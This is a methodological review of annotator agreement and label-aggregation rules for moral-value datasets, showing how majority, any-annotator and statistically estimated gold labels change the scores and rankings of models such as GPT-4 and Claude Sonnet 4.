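Hoover and colleagues report both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK for each topic and each pole of a foundation. Their whole-corpus column repeats the Hurricane Sandy column in every row, presumably by mistake, so only the topic figures are usable. They conclude from PABAK that agreement is "reasonably high". For fairness in the hate-speech tweets, however, a PABAK of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.03 imply that when one annotator marked fairness, another did so about one time in twenty. For loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets, PABAK is lower, at 0.87, but kappa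 is 0.64, and the second annotator agreed about two times in three. Rarity alone does not explain the differences in kappa. Authority is rare in both the Black Lives Matter and the election tweets, but it was much harder to agree on in the election tweets, where kappa is 0.18 rather than 0.54. The PABAKs are almost the same, at 0.90 for Black Lives Matter and 0.89 for the election.

### Reading a low coefficient

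A low kappa is a warning that the majority labels rest on narrow votes. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of texts, that 10 percent express a value, and that each of three annotators notices it in half of those texts and marks it by mistake in 5 percent of the others. Kappa is then 0.21 and PABAK is 0.73. Of the texts that receive the gold label under the majority rule, 78 percent receive it by two votes to one, so changing one of the two positive votes would remove it.

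The coefficient does not show which annotators are wrong. In this invented case, where the truth is known, about a quarter of the lone marks are correct and about 15 percent of the two-to-one majorities are mistaken, but a different mixture of oversights, slips and real ambiguity could produce the same 0.21. Knowing who made the lone marks does not help much either. If one of the two purity annotators had made all eight, Cohen's kappa would have been 0.31 instead of 0.29, and that annotator might be unusually perceptive or might apply the label unusually freely.

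Researchers nevertheless use low coefficients to argue for particular ways of treating minority labels. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which trained classifiers on the Twitter, Reddit and news labels, takes the middling PABAKs for Twitter and Reddit as a sign that the task is subjective, and therefore as a reason to use the any-annotator rule. This may be the right rule, but the coefficients can't justify it, because careless marking would lower them just as much and would be a reason not to use the rule.

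### Reliability and validity

A high coefficient is evidence of reliability, meaning that annotators apply a scheme consistently. Validity is a separate property, meaning that the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. As James points out, biased or oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement. If a team told its annotators to mark purity whenever a tweet mentions prayer, kappa might approach 1, but the labels would be wrong for every tweet that mentions prayer only in passing. Hoover and colleagues discouraged rules of thumb partly to avoid such inflated agreement, so some of their low kappas result from a deliberate choice.

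Experience with a project can raise agreement in the same way. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts that use moral appeals to press a demand, three experts and two student assistants labelled 150 passages, of which 73 were moralizing. Because the classes were almost equal in size, prevalence hardly affects the comparison. The experts agreed with one another most. They may have read more accurately or absorbed the project's definitions more thoroughly, and agreement alone doesn't show which.

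Agreement can be high even when annotators show almost no sign of telling good items from bad. In another part of their study, Sorensen and colleagues asked three crowd workers to check the values that GPT-4 had generated. Individual workers approved 97 percent of them, and all three approved 91 percent. Three workers who each approved 97 percent at random would also all approve about 91 percent (0.97³ = 0.913), and the reported kappa was 0.04. The 91 percent figure therefore adds no evidence beyond the 97 percent approval rate, although nearly all the values may well have been good, and Sorensen and colleagues are right that skewed data depress kappa. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports very low kappas for rating-scale questions but treats a PABAK-type coefficient of 0.79 to 0.92 as support for the validity of its human evaluation, which such data do not justify.

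### Whether the usual cut-offs fit

By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one above 0.667 permits tentative conclusions. On another common scale, by Landis and Koch, anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect". *Empathic Conversations* (2022), which reports alphas below 0.667 for its own dataset, objects that researchers keep applying Krippendorff's criterion despite repeated advice, including from Krippendorff, that it does not suit every study.

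Value labels seldom reach the 0.667 cut-off. None of the topic-level kappas that Hoover and colleagues report does. In *MoralCLIP* (2025), which labelled images for moral foundations, alpha ranged from 0.184 for fairness to 0.417 for care. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "canceling", found an alpha of 0.501 for the stance of a text but only 0.222 for its moral acceptability. Agreement is sometimes high. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.92 for posts about protecting animals, and suggests that the topics with high agreement were the explicitly moral ones. A strict cut-off would therefore favour datasets of explicit moral language and exclude much of the implicit moral language that researchers most need help finding.

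How strict a cut-off is also depends on prevalence. For a value that each of two annotators marks in half of 100 texts, a kappa of 0.8 allows 10 disagreements. For one that each marks in 6 texts, it allows 2. PABAK has the opposite problem, because any value marked in fewer than 5 percent of labels automatically scores above 0.8. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, rates all its PABAKs "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, for translations that the validators overwhelmingly accepted.

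A low alpha is still a problem when a dataset keeps only one gold label per text. At an alpha of 0.3, another panel would often have produced a different label, so every score computed from those labels is also unstable. If the dataset keeps every annotator's answers, the same alpha may accurately describe how people read the texts and may be no reason to discard the data.

One defense of the published labels is that they combine several annotators' judgments, which makes them more reliable than one person's. James cites work by Wong and Paritosh that measures the reliability of the combined labels for this reason. A standard approximation, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average over n interchangeable annotators as nα / (1 + (n − 1)α). If α is 0.3, the average over three annotators has a reliability of 0.56, and it takes ten annotators to reach 0.8. Most tweets in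 the Twitter corpus have three or four annotators.

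## How the choice of rule changes a model's score

Suppose three annotators judge 100 texts for a single value. In 60 texts, none of them marks the value. One marks it in 20, two mark it in 10, and all three mark it in the last 10. Two models then label the same texts.

| Annotators who marked the value | Texts | Model A's marks | Model B's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| One | 20 | 14 | 2 |
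| Two | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Three | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 20 |

Under the majority rule, 20 texts have the gold label "present". Model A has 19 true positives, 17 false positives and 1 false negative, for an F1 of 0.68. Model B has 17 true positives, 3 false positives and 3 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.85.

Under the any-annotator rule, the number of gold positives rises to 40. The 14 single-vote texts that Model A marked change from false positives to true positives, giving it 33 true positives, 3 false positives and 7 false negatives. The 18 single-vote texts that Model B left unmarked become false negatives, giving it 19 true positives, 1 false positive and 21 false negatives. With the same answers from both models, Model A now leads by 0.87 to 0.63.

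| Gold label | Gold positives | F1, Model A | F1, Model B | F1, average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 20 of 100 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Any-annotator rule | 40 of 100 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Split items dropped | 10 of 70 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the average annotator's score. The three annotators made 70 marks in total, or about 23 each. Under the any-annotator rule, every mark is correct, but the average annotator misses 42 percent of the gold positives because the gold labels combine all three annotators' marks. Model B scores higher than the average annotator under the majority rule and lower under the any-annotator rule, while the reverse is true of Model A.

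The reversal follows from the formula for F1, which is twice the true positives divided by the number of texts the model marked plus the number of gold positives. When a rule adds a group of texts to the gold positives, F1 rises if the model marked more than F1/2 of that group and falls if it marked less. Model A's F1 rises because it marked 70 percent of the single-vote texts, above its threshold of 34 percent, while Model B's falls because it marked 10 percent, below its threshold of 43 percent. A model can therefore gain from the any-annotator rule while missing most minority labels. If its F1 is 0.5, it needs to find only slightly more than a quarter of them.

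Which model is better depends on how often a lone label, one given by a single annotator, is right. If every text with two or three votes expresses the value, and the models are no more likely to mark a text when its lone label is right than when it is wrong, then the two models tie when about 34 percent of lone labels are right. Model A is better if the share is higher, and Model B is better if it is lower. The majority rule sets this share to zero and the any-annotator rule sets it to one, so neither rule estimates it.

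### Dropping the split items

Dropping the 30 split items reduces Model A's errors from 18 under the majority rule to 3, and Model B's from 6 to 1. Those items make up 30 percent of the texts but accounted for five sixths of each model's errors. Dropping them also hides the main difference between the models, which is how they treat a value that one reader in three sees.

The effect appears in real data on offensive language. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) divided a test set by how much its annotators agreed and found that F1 dropped sharply as agreement fell. On the most ambiguous texts, the best choice of training data gave an F1 of only 0.574. The paper warns that a benchmark without such texts can produce high scores simply because it has few challenging examples.

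Filtering can happen without a deliberate search for ambiguous texts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and model judgements on ethical questions, leaves an item out of a measure when its three annotators produced no usable majority. This is better than forcing a label onto the item, and the paper treats the majority as a practical reference point, not as moral truth. But the agreement figure covers only the items on which at least two annotators gave the same answer.

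### Changing the labels and keeping the answers

To isolate the effect of a rule, a researcher has to keep the texts and the model's answers fixed and change only the human labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) does this with three human coders per text. Agreement between language models and humans, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was on average 0.08 higher when the models were compared with the human majority than with one coder at a time. Taking a vote among the models instead of the humans raised agreement by 0.07. The paper suggests that voting reduces variation between individual annotators. However, the gain would look the same whether the vote removed careless mistakes or well-thought-out minority readings.

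The choice of rule can also change how models rank. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) compared programs that detect features in images. In every case study except the one on landslides, a program's rank depended on how the researchers built the reference labels. Scores also rose as the labels required more agreement among annotators, presumably because people agree most about the features that are easiest to see.

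For value labels, requiring more agreement can instead lower a model's score. In *Leveraging LLMs for subjective value detection in argument statements*, Gorter (2024) had five computer science students label 50 arguments about local energy policy with the 54 values from the ValueEval list. The students agreed barely more than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.01), and together they typically gave an argument almost 11 different values. A small version of the language model Llama 3 had an F1 of 0.199 when it could choose any number of values. Its F1 fell to 0.029 when a value needed at least three of five votes to count. Few of the students' values can have reached three votes, which left few labels for the model to match. Gorter also applied the threshold to five runs of the model, so the drop does not measure the effect of the labelling rule alone.

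Ren and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus to compare a standard classifier, built on the language model BERT, with versions that also learn each annotator's labelling habits. The most elaborate version was best at predicting individual annotations, with a macro-F1 of 72.8 against 62.6 for the standard classifier, but it did clearly worse than the standard classifier on aggregated labels. The two tests also differed in how the models were used. In the test on individual annotations, the elaborate version received the identity of the annotator whose label it had to predict. For the aggregated labels, Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, many of whom had never labelled similar tweets, while they trained the standard classifier directly on aggregated labels. The result is good evidence that a model that does well at one task won't necessarily do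 well at the other, but it can't show how much the rule by itself matters.

### GPT-4 under a 50 percent threshold

Three studies from 2025 tested language models on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and reached very different conclusions. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, counted a foundation as present if at least half of a comment's annotators marked it. They tested six language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, along with an older type of classifier.

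"Majority and Minority Annotator Labels in the Evaluation of Moral Value Classification" first reduces the corpus to 2,837 comments about everyday life and 2,757 about US politics, roughly 31 percent of the original. It leaves out the French politics comments because annotators agreed so little about them. It also drops comments with only one annotator, those whose annotators were unsure, and those labelled both "non-moral" and with a moral foundation. These filters should make the test easier, although the paper gives no scores for the removed comments.

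GPT-4 had the highest F1, at 0.55. It did better on everyday comments (0.61) than on US politics (0.49), which Bulla and colleagues attribute mainly to lower agreement among the annotators of the political comments. That explanation seems too general given their results for single foundations. GPT-4's F1 for care was 0.78 on everyday comments and 0.55 on political ones, but it did slightly better on politics for fairness, loyalty and authority. If disagreement among annotators explains the gap, it must have affected care far more than the other foundations.

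The 0.55 is also a weighted average, in which common foundations count for more. The plain average of GPT-4's five scores is 0.45, because it did much worse on authority (0.30) than on care (0.69). GPT-4 usually erred by marking too many values, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.70. This pattern would be expected if it marked values that only a minority of annotators saw and that the gold label leaves out.

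To find out whether 0.55 is a good score, Bulla and colleagues tested human annotators the same way, using only the everyday comments. For each of the six annotators, they built the gold label from the others' labels and scored both that annotator and the models against it. Each annotator therefore had no influence on the label used to score them, unlike the average annotator in the invented example.

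GPT-4 had a weighted average F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the humans. It led on all five foundations, most clearly on care (0.83 to 0.73) and purity (0.39 to 0.29). GPT-4 got these scores with two prompts, first deciding whether a comment was moral and then naming the foundations. With a single prompt for both steps, it scored 0.56, below the humans. The claim that it outperforms an average annotator therefore depends on choosing the better prompt after seeing the results.

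The gold label in this comparison may also be more inclusive than its 50 percent threshold suggests. Each comment had at least three annotators. If that count includes the one whom the researchers removed, many comments have only two left, so a label meets the threshold if either annotator chose it.

One unusual annotator could change whether the humans or GPT-4 scored higher. On the simpler question of whether a comment is moral at all, the humans had an F1 of 0.84 and GPT-4 had 0.81. But one annotator had labelled almost nothing as moral, and GPT-4's F1 on that person's comments was only 0.20. The unweighted average over the other five annotators is 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for the humans.

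Bulla and colleagues caution that a model can get a superhuman score without understanding morality any better than people do. The gold label averages human judgements, so the model only has to come closer to that average than a typical person does. The score measures agreement with the rest of the panel, so an annotator who consistently takes a minority reading will score badly however well they read.

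### The same corpus when one vote is enough

In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska published *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, which applied the any-annotator rule to nearly all of the Reddit corpus and to the Twitter corpus. They compared five language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained on the labelled texts. They concluded that language models systematically under-detect moral content. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5 percent of the comments labelled for sanctity, 57.3 percent of those labelled for authority and 53.5 percent of those labelled for loyalty.

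The F1 scores in *The Moral Gap* and in Bulla and colleagues' earlier study are almost the same, although the conclusions sound opposite. The plain average over the five foundations is 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4 in *The Moral Gap* and 0.45 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The match is partly a coincidence, because the models and the selection of comments differ. Still, much of the contrast between the conclusions comes from what each study compared the models with. Bulla and colleagues compared them with individual annotators, who also do poorly, while Skórski and Landowska compared them with DeBERTa, which averaged 0.58.

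DeBERTa had an advantage that has little to do with understanding morality. It trained on four fifths of the same corpus, so it could learn how these annotators label and how inclusive the pooled labels are. When it trained on the other corpus instead, its average F1 on Reddit fell to 0.49, only slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's. Its published miss rates should also be read with caution because they do not match the recall printed beside them. For sanctity, the published miss rate is 13 percent, but the recall of 0.57 implies a miss rate of 43 percent. The two figures probably come from different cut-offs on the model's confidence.

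Skórski and Landowska offer further evidence of under-detection. The language models assigned fewer foundations per text than the gold labels contained, and they needed explicit instructions to find more. Under the any-annotator rule, however, a person working alone would usually assign fewer too, because the gold label includes every value that any of the three or more annotators marked. The average annotator in the invented example missed 42 percent of the gold positives without a single false positive. *The Moral Gap* has no human baseline, so its miss rates can't show whether the models miss more than a person would.

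### Two miss rates for one model

A month later the same researchers, Skorski and Landowska, published *Beyond Human Judgment*, which used a version of the Dawid–Skene model to estimate a hidden true label for every text instead of counting votes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on the Reddit, Twitter and news data, and reported that the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. This time they found that it was humans who under-detected moral values.

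Both papers evaluate Claude Sonnet 4, apparently on the same 17,885 Reddit comments. Each cell of the table gives first the percentage of comments expressing the foundation that the model missed, then the percentage of the other comments that the model marked by mistake.

| Foundation | Any-annotator rule, simple prompt | Any-annotator rule, engineered prompt | Estimated true label |
|---|---|---|---|
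| Sanctity | 69.5 / 6.4 | 60.5 / 11.6 | 7.9 / 9.5 |
| Authority | 57.3 / 14.4 | 45.3 / 22.2 | 16.5 / 17.2 |
| Loyalty | 53.5 / 10.0 | 44.6 / 18.3 | 8.7 / 19.5 |
| Fairness | 49.3 / 20.1 | 42.9 / 25.5 | 12.3 / 27.2 |
| Care | 31.6 / 19.2 | 25.6 / 24.4 | 5.3 / 15.2 |

The change of rule may not explain the whole drop, from 69.5 to 7.9 percent for sanctity and from 31.6 to 5.3 percent for care, because the prompts were different too. Prompts can affect scores considerably. In *The Moral Gap*, a more elaborate prompt reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misses for sanctity by 9 points. For its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, the reduction was more than 26 points, from 69.5 to 43.0 percent, but the false marks tripled. In *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), asking about all five foundations at once instead of one at a time raised F1 on Reddit comments from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for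 sanctity.

The published error rates can be used to check roughly how much the prompt contributed. They imply that in *The Moral Gap*, Claude Sonnet 4 marked sanctity in about 9 percent of Reddit comments with the simple prompt and 14 or 15 percent with the engineered one. *Beyond Human Judgment* does not give the estimated prevalence of sanctity, but if it is between 3 and 10 percent, the model marked sanctity in 12 to 18 percent of comments there. The model therefore probably behaved more as it did with the engineered prompt, so 60.5 percent is the fairer figure to compare with 7.9 percent. For care, the model seems to have marked about a third of comments in both papers.

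Most of the gap comes from a change in which comments count as misses. Under the any-annotator rule, about 10 percent of the comments express sanctity, and the model with the engineered prompt missed sanctity in about 6 percent of all comments. Under the estimated labels, it missed sanctity in fewer than 1 percent. Most of the difference must be comments that at least one annotator marked as expressing sanctity but neither the model nor the statistical method did.

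### When the model helps to set the answer

Skorski and Landowska counted each language model as one more annotator and estimated the true labels from all the annotators' answers, including the model's. Each model therefore helped determine the labels used to score it, which could bias the score in its favor.

Claude Sonnet 4's vote can change the probability that a comment expresses a moral value by a lot. The table shows this probability for sanctity, with and without the model's vote. It assumes that three annotators have the average human error rates that *Beyond Human Judgment* reports for sanctity on Reddit, and that 10 percent of comments express sanctity.

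| Human marks | Humans only | Model also marks it | Model does not mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| One of three | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Two of three | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

When one person in three marks sanctity, the model's label determines whether the value is judged more likely present or absent, so the model is counted as right either way. When two of the three mark sanctity and the model does not, the probability that the value is present is 0.45, so the model's label can even overturn the human majority. These figures apply averages to an invented panel and do not reproduce the study's labels, but they show how a miss rate of 60 percent could fall below 10 percent.

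The model's vote counts for so much because its estimated error rates are low, and the method calculates those rates from labels that the model helped to set. The method can still expose a poor model, since one that marked comments at random would seldom match the human marks and its estimated error rates would be high. But it gives a reasonably good model an advantage of unknown size. Skorski and Landowska could have removed this advantage by estimating the true labels from the human answers alone and then scoring the model.

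The rule behind this advantage also lowers the human annotators' scores. Whenever the statistical model accepts a value that only one annotator marked, the two who did not mark it probably count as having missed it. Skorski and Landowska take the high human miss rates as a sign that people overlook real moral content, and some annotators surely did. But a cautious annotator who leaves a weak hint unmarked may be applying a stricter standard, and the statistical model would still count the omission as an error.

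Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert about selected posts in which a model found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the model in most cases. This is some evidence that the annotators missed moral content, but the check covered only posts with extra labels from a model, so it doesn't measure what the models missed. In one odd example, a comment calls a therapist's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful", yet according to the paper no annotator detected moral language in it. Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. The Reddit annotators may have used their separate label for thin morality, in which case they noticed the moral language and disagreed with the model only about whether it belonged to a foundation.

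On the Reddit data, the ranking "in the top quarter of annotators" compares each model with six human annotators. The 100th percentile, which Claude Sonnet 4 reached for care, authority and sanctity, therefore means first of seven, and the 14th means last. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick came last at deciding whether a comment expresses any foundation, and both were at the 43rd percentile for fairness. In the news data, most segments have only one human annotation, so their estimated truth depends on one person and the model.

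The percentiles use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of present values that an annotator marks and the share of absent values that they leave unmarked. It gives the rates of misses and false marks equal weight however rare a value is, which favours a model that marks freely. For authority on Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4's balanced accuracy is 83 percent and the average human's is 69 percent. If authority were present in 5 percent of comments, the model would score lower than the average human on F1, at 0.33 against 0.36, with the same error rates and the same gold labels.

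The method also assumes that annotators make their errors independently. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which uses several language models to check company accounts, cites work showing that correlated errors can change which label is most probable. Language models are especially likely to share errors because they share training data. Skorski and Landowska avoided that problem by fitting each language model separately, but they could not do so for annotators who had trained together.

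None of this makes the estimated labels worse than a vote, since they use information about individual annotators that both simpler rules discard. Together, *The Moral Gap* and *Beyond Human Judgment* show that Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate for sanctity can be about 60 percent or about 8 percent, depending largely on how the rule treats labels that only one person chose. They do not show whether the model reads moral language better than people do.

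Newer models have superseded all the language models in these three studies, so the scores in those studies don't show what current systems can do. No study from 2026 appears to have scored newer models on the moral foundations corpora under several rules. Ren and colleagues came closest, but they used BERT, a much older model. Such a comparison would need only one set of answers from each model, because the individual human labels for the Twitter and Reddit corpora are public.

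## How well the majority label represents individual annotators

A classifier can match the majority label closely and still match some annotators badly. Suppose ten people label a set of posts for loyalty, and a researcher scores a classifier against each person's labels separately. The classifier gets an F1 of 0.80 for eight people and 0.40 for the other two. The per-annotator score is the average of the ten results, 0.72. The worst-off score is the average for the fifth of annotators whom the classifier matches least, which here is 0.40.

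Both measures come from van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They based the worst-off score on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a fair society does as much as it can for its worst-off members. Their score covers the lowest tenth of annotators, while Falk and Lapesa later used the lowest fifth.

One experiment trained a small language model to detect care in the Twitter corpus. The version trained on all the annotations at once had the best F1 against the majority label, at 81.1 out of 100, but scored only 51.2 against individual annotators and 37.7 for the worst-off tenth of annotators. Other versions added labels in stages, choosing one annotator at a time. They scored up to 4.5 points lower against the majority label but 7 to 10 points higher against individual annotators. Their scores for the worst-off tenth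 ranged from 35.1 to 42.3.

Some of these versions favored annotators who often gave the rarer label. But choosing annotators at random raised the per-annotator score about as much, and adding whole panels in stages raised it somewhat less. All the versions that chose single annotators ended up using more than 94 percent of the annotations. The gain therefore probably came more from training in stages than from focusing on minority labels.

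An annotator's score can be low for reasons that have little to do with how that person reads. If an annotator never marked purity in the test tweets, a classifier that marks it even once gets an F1 of zero for purity on that person's labels, even if the two agree on nearly every tweet. Small samples can also produce low scores. Van der Meer and colleagues also used a hate-speech dataset in which about 8,000 people rated 50,000 comments. On whether a comment dehumanizes its target, every model had a worst-off score of exactly zero, which they attributed to high disagreement. But with three ratings per comment, the average person rated about 19 comments, only about two of which would have been in the test set. With so few comments and a five-point scale, many people would score zero by chance alone.

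### How closely the majority label matches its own annotators

Falk and Lapesa compared the majority label with each annotator's labels. F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 on Twitter, from 0.62 to 0.83 on Reddit and from 0.63 to 0.99 on ValueEval. A single gold label therefore summarizes some annotators' answers well but others' poorly.

The match may be worse than these figures suggest, because each annotator's own vote apparently counted toward the majority label they were compared with. Suppose three people each mark a value in a random 20 percent of texts. They agree only by chance, yet each has an F1 of 0.47 against the majority of the three, because their own vote often decides the majority.

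Some of the gold labels also reflect the researchers' decisions more than the annotators' choices. Falk and Lapesa count exactly half the votes as a majority, but on some texts no label received even half. They labelled 2,216 such tweets non-moral, about 7 percent of the Twitter data. They labelled 2,851 such Reddit comments "thin morality", about 16 percent of the Reddit data. Some of these comments may have received a label that none of their annotators chose.

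They then trained one version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the majority labels and another on soft labels, meaning the share of annotators who marked each value. The table gives the F1 scores of both versions and of the human majority label.

| Corpus | Source of the predictions | Against the majority | Per annotator | Worst-off fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Human majority label | n/a | 0.650 | 0.531 |
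| Twitter | RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.540 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa, soft labels | 0.821 | 0.728 | 0.547 |
| Reddit | Human majority label | n/a | 0.745 | 0.648 |
| Reddit | RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.665 |
| Reddit | RoBERTa, soft labels | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| ValueEval | Human majority label | n/a | 0.795 | 0.632 |
| ValueEval | RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.639 | 0.619 | 0.519 |
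| ValueEval | RoBERTa, soft labels | 0.634 | 0.615 | 0.526 |

On Twitter, the model trained on majority labels scores 0.828 against the majority, almost 10 points lower against the average annotator, and another 19 points lower against the fifth of annotators it matches least well. Reporting only the 0.828 would hide this 29-point gap. The gaps are much smaller in the other two corpora. On Reddit, the model matches the average annotator almost exactly as well as it matches the majority, perhaps because the "thin morality" labels made the majority harder to predict.

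On Twitter, the table shows a model that imitates the majority label imperfectly but matches individuals better (0.733) than the majority label does (0.650), which is hard to explain. The model would gain almost nothing by also marking values that only one annotator saw. By the rule in the previous section, extra marks help only if they are right more than about 33 percent of the time, half of 0.650, and a mark that one annotator in three shares is right for a random member of the panel 33 percent of the time. The two figures probably cover different texts or annotators, so it is safer to compare the models with each other than with the human majority.

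Training on soft labels did little for the worst-off annotators, even though these labels include minority judgments. The worst-off score rose only from 0.540 to 0.547 on Twitter, with a reported spread of about 0.035 for each figure. It rose by the same 0.007 on ValueEval and fell from 0.665 to 0.620 on Reddit. Falk and Lapesa describe the soft version as fairer in some cases, but the improvements are tiny. The Reddit result is also shaky, because the worst-off fifth of its five annotators is one person.

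The effect is probably small because F1 is calculated from yes-or-no labels. A model that has learned that a third of annotators see loyalty in a tweet will presumably label loyalty "absent", just like a model trained on the majority label. Falk and Lapesa found that soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to the spread of human answers, but rounding those probabilities to yes or no discards most of that advantage.

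Soft labels helped more with Flan-T5, a language model that follows written instructions. Falk and Lapesa trained one version to predict how many of 30 annotators would choose each label. Its worst-off score was higher than the majority-trained version's on all three corpora (0.544 versus 0.484 on Twitter), but never higher than the better RoBERTa version's.

### Predicting whose label it is

A model that gives one answer per text will contradict at least one annotator whenever the annotators disagree. Ren and colleagues avoided this by specifying which annotator's label the model had to predict. For each foundation in the Twitter corpus, their models predict the virtue, the vice or "absent".

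They compared three models. The standard one is BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, which takes only the tweet as input. A simple variant adds three numbers for each of the 23 annotators, which raise or lower that person's chance of answering "virtue", "vice" or "absent" by the same amount for every tweet. It can learn that an annotator marks harm often, but not that the same annotator sees harm mainly in tweets about the police. The most elaborate variant can learn such patterns because each annotator has a separate final layer of 771 numbers that weight the features of the text.

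Macro-F1 on individual annotations, averaged over the five foundations, was 62.6 for standard BERT, 66.8 for the simple variant and 72.8 for the elaborate one. The table shows each variant's gain over standard BERT in points.

| Foundation | Gain, simple variant | Gain, elaborate variant |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Care | 2.8 | 7.7 |
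| Fairness | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The largest gains are for purity and authority, two of the foundations on which annotators agreed least. For the virtue of purity, F1 rose from 33.5 to 60.0. At least part of the disagreement in this corpus is therefore systematic, because knowing the annotator's name would not help a model predict minority labels if they were random mistakes.

Systematic differences between annotators can simply be differences in how often they use each label. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in the simple variant with ones calculated from each annotator's label frequencies, it performed about as well. The rise from 62.6 to 66.8 therefore mostly reflects how often annotators apply labels. Ren and colleagues note that the learned numbers differ in size from the calculated ones, and argue that the learned ones capture something more. That may be true, but using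 them did not noticeably improve predictions.

The further rise to 72.8 must come from something other than overall label frequency. Annotators may have read the same text differently, but they also fall into clusters that labelled different topics, and some pairs have no tweets in common. An annotator's identity therefore carries information about which tweets are being labelled and how that cluster labelled them. Giving a model only the annotator's cluster and measuring how much of the gain remains could separate this effect from differences in reading.

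There is some evidence of personal differences between annotators within a cluster. In the simple variant, four annotators who labelled similar tweets had distinct patterns. Two leaned towards "absent" for both care and fairness. The other two leaned towards harm and away from care, but on fairness one gave few virtue labels and the other gave many. An annotator's tendencies can thus vary between foundations, which a single measure of how readily they assign labels would not capture.

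Predicting individual annotators' labels more accurately did not improve predictions of the aggregated labels. On aggregated labels, the simple variant did about as well as standard BERT. The elaborate variant did worse, and Ren and colleagues found the largest drops for the foundations where it had gained most on individual labels. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use the elaborate variant on new text, where there is no annotator to specify.

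### Comparing a model with a person left out of the panel

A per-annotator score of 0.73 is hard to interpret unless we know how well annotators agree with each other. A leave-one-out baseline, like the one Bulla and colleagues used on Reddit, measures this. For each annotator, the researcher builds a gold label from the other annotators and scores both that annotator and the model against it, then averages the results.

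Computing the majority label without the annotator being scored removes the advantage of their own vote. For three annotators who each mark 20 percent of texts at random, F1 falls from 0.47 to 0.26 if a mark from either of the other two is enough, or to 0.07 if both must agree. The method therefore has a weakness with small panels: two remaining annotators have no majority when they disagree, so the result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule.

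Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and calculate, for each text, the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out. The model has the advantage on a text if its share is at least as high. They then test whether the model has the advantage often enough to count as a win over that person. Because human work costs more, the test allows a model to win while being slightly worse. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

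Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal model under this test always predicts the majority vote. In the factory post, for example, Ana marked loyalty and Ben and Carla did not. A model that answers "absent" beats Ana, because both of the other annotators agree with it and neither agrees with her, and it ties with Ben and Carla. A model that answers "present" only ties with all three. A model could therefore get a perfect result without giving any minority readings. They suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

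Real models do not always match the majority. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 language models and three human coders labelled political texts for 14 tasks, one of which was detecting moral rhetoric. The paper reports how often a model agrees with one coder when the other two disagree. That coder must then belong to the majority of the three, so the figure is also the share of split items on which the models gave the majority's answer. It was about 66 percent for the tasks with higher human agreement and about 65 percent for the rest. The models therefore gave the lone coder's answer on about a third of the split items, and scoring against the majority would have counted all of those answers as errors.

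A model can also come close to a leave-one-out human baseline on one measure and fall well short on another. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six experts labeled 12 long interviews with people in China. For each interview, each expert picked the most prominent values from a list of 58. The researchers then grouped these into Schwartz's ten basic values and took a majority vote to find the top three. The experts had an average F1 of 58.2 against the majority vote of the other experts, and the best language model, a version of Qwen3, had 56.6. Choosing three values at random would give 30. With only 12 interviews, the gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. But on a measure that also rewards putting the values in the right order, the experts scored 52.0 and the model 37.1.

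Kostina and colleagues call the experts' score a "human ceiling", but the caution from Bulla and colleagues also applies here, because a model can exceed that score just by staying closer to the average judgement than a typical expert does. Combining models also seems to bring the answer closer to the average judgement. In the same study, a majority vote among three models scored about 9.5 F1 points higher than those models did on average.

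### A thousand readers and their disagreements

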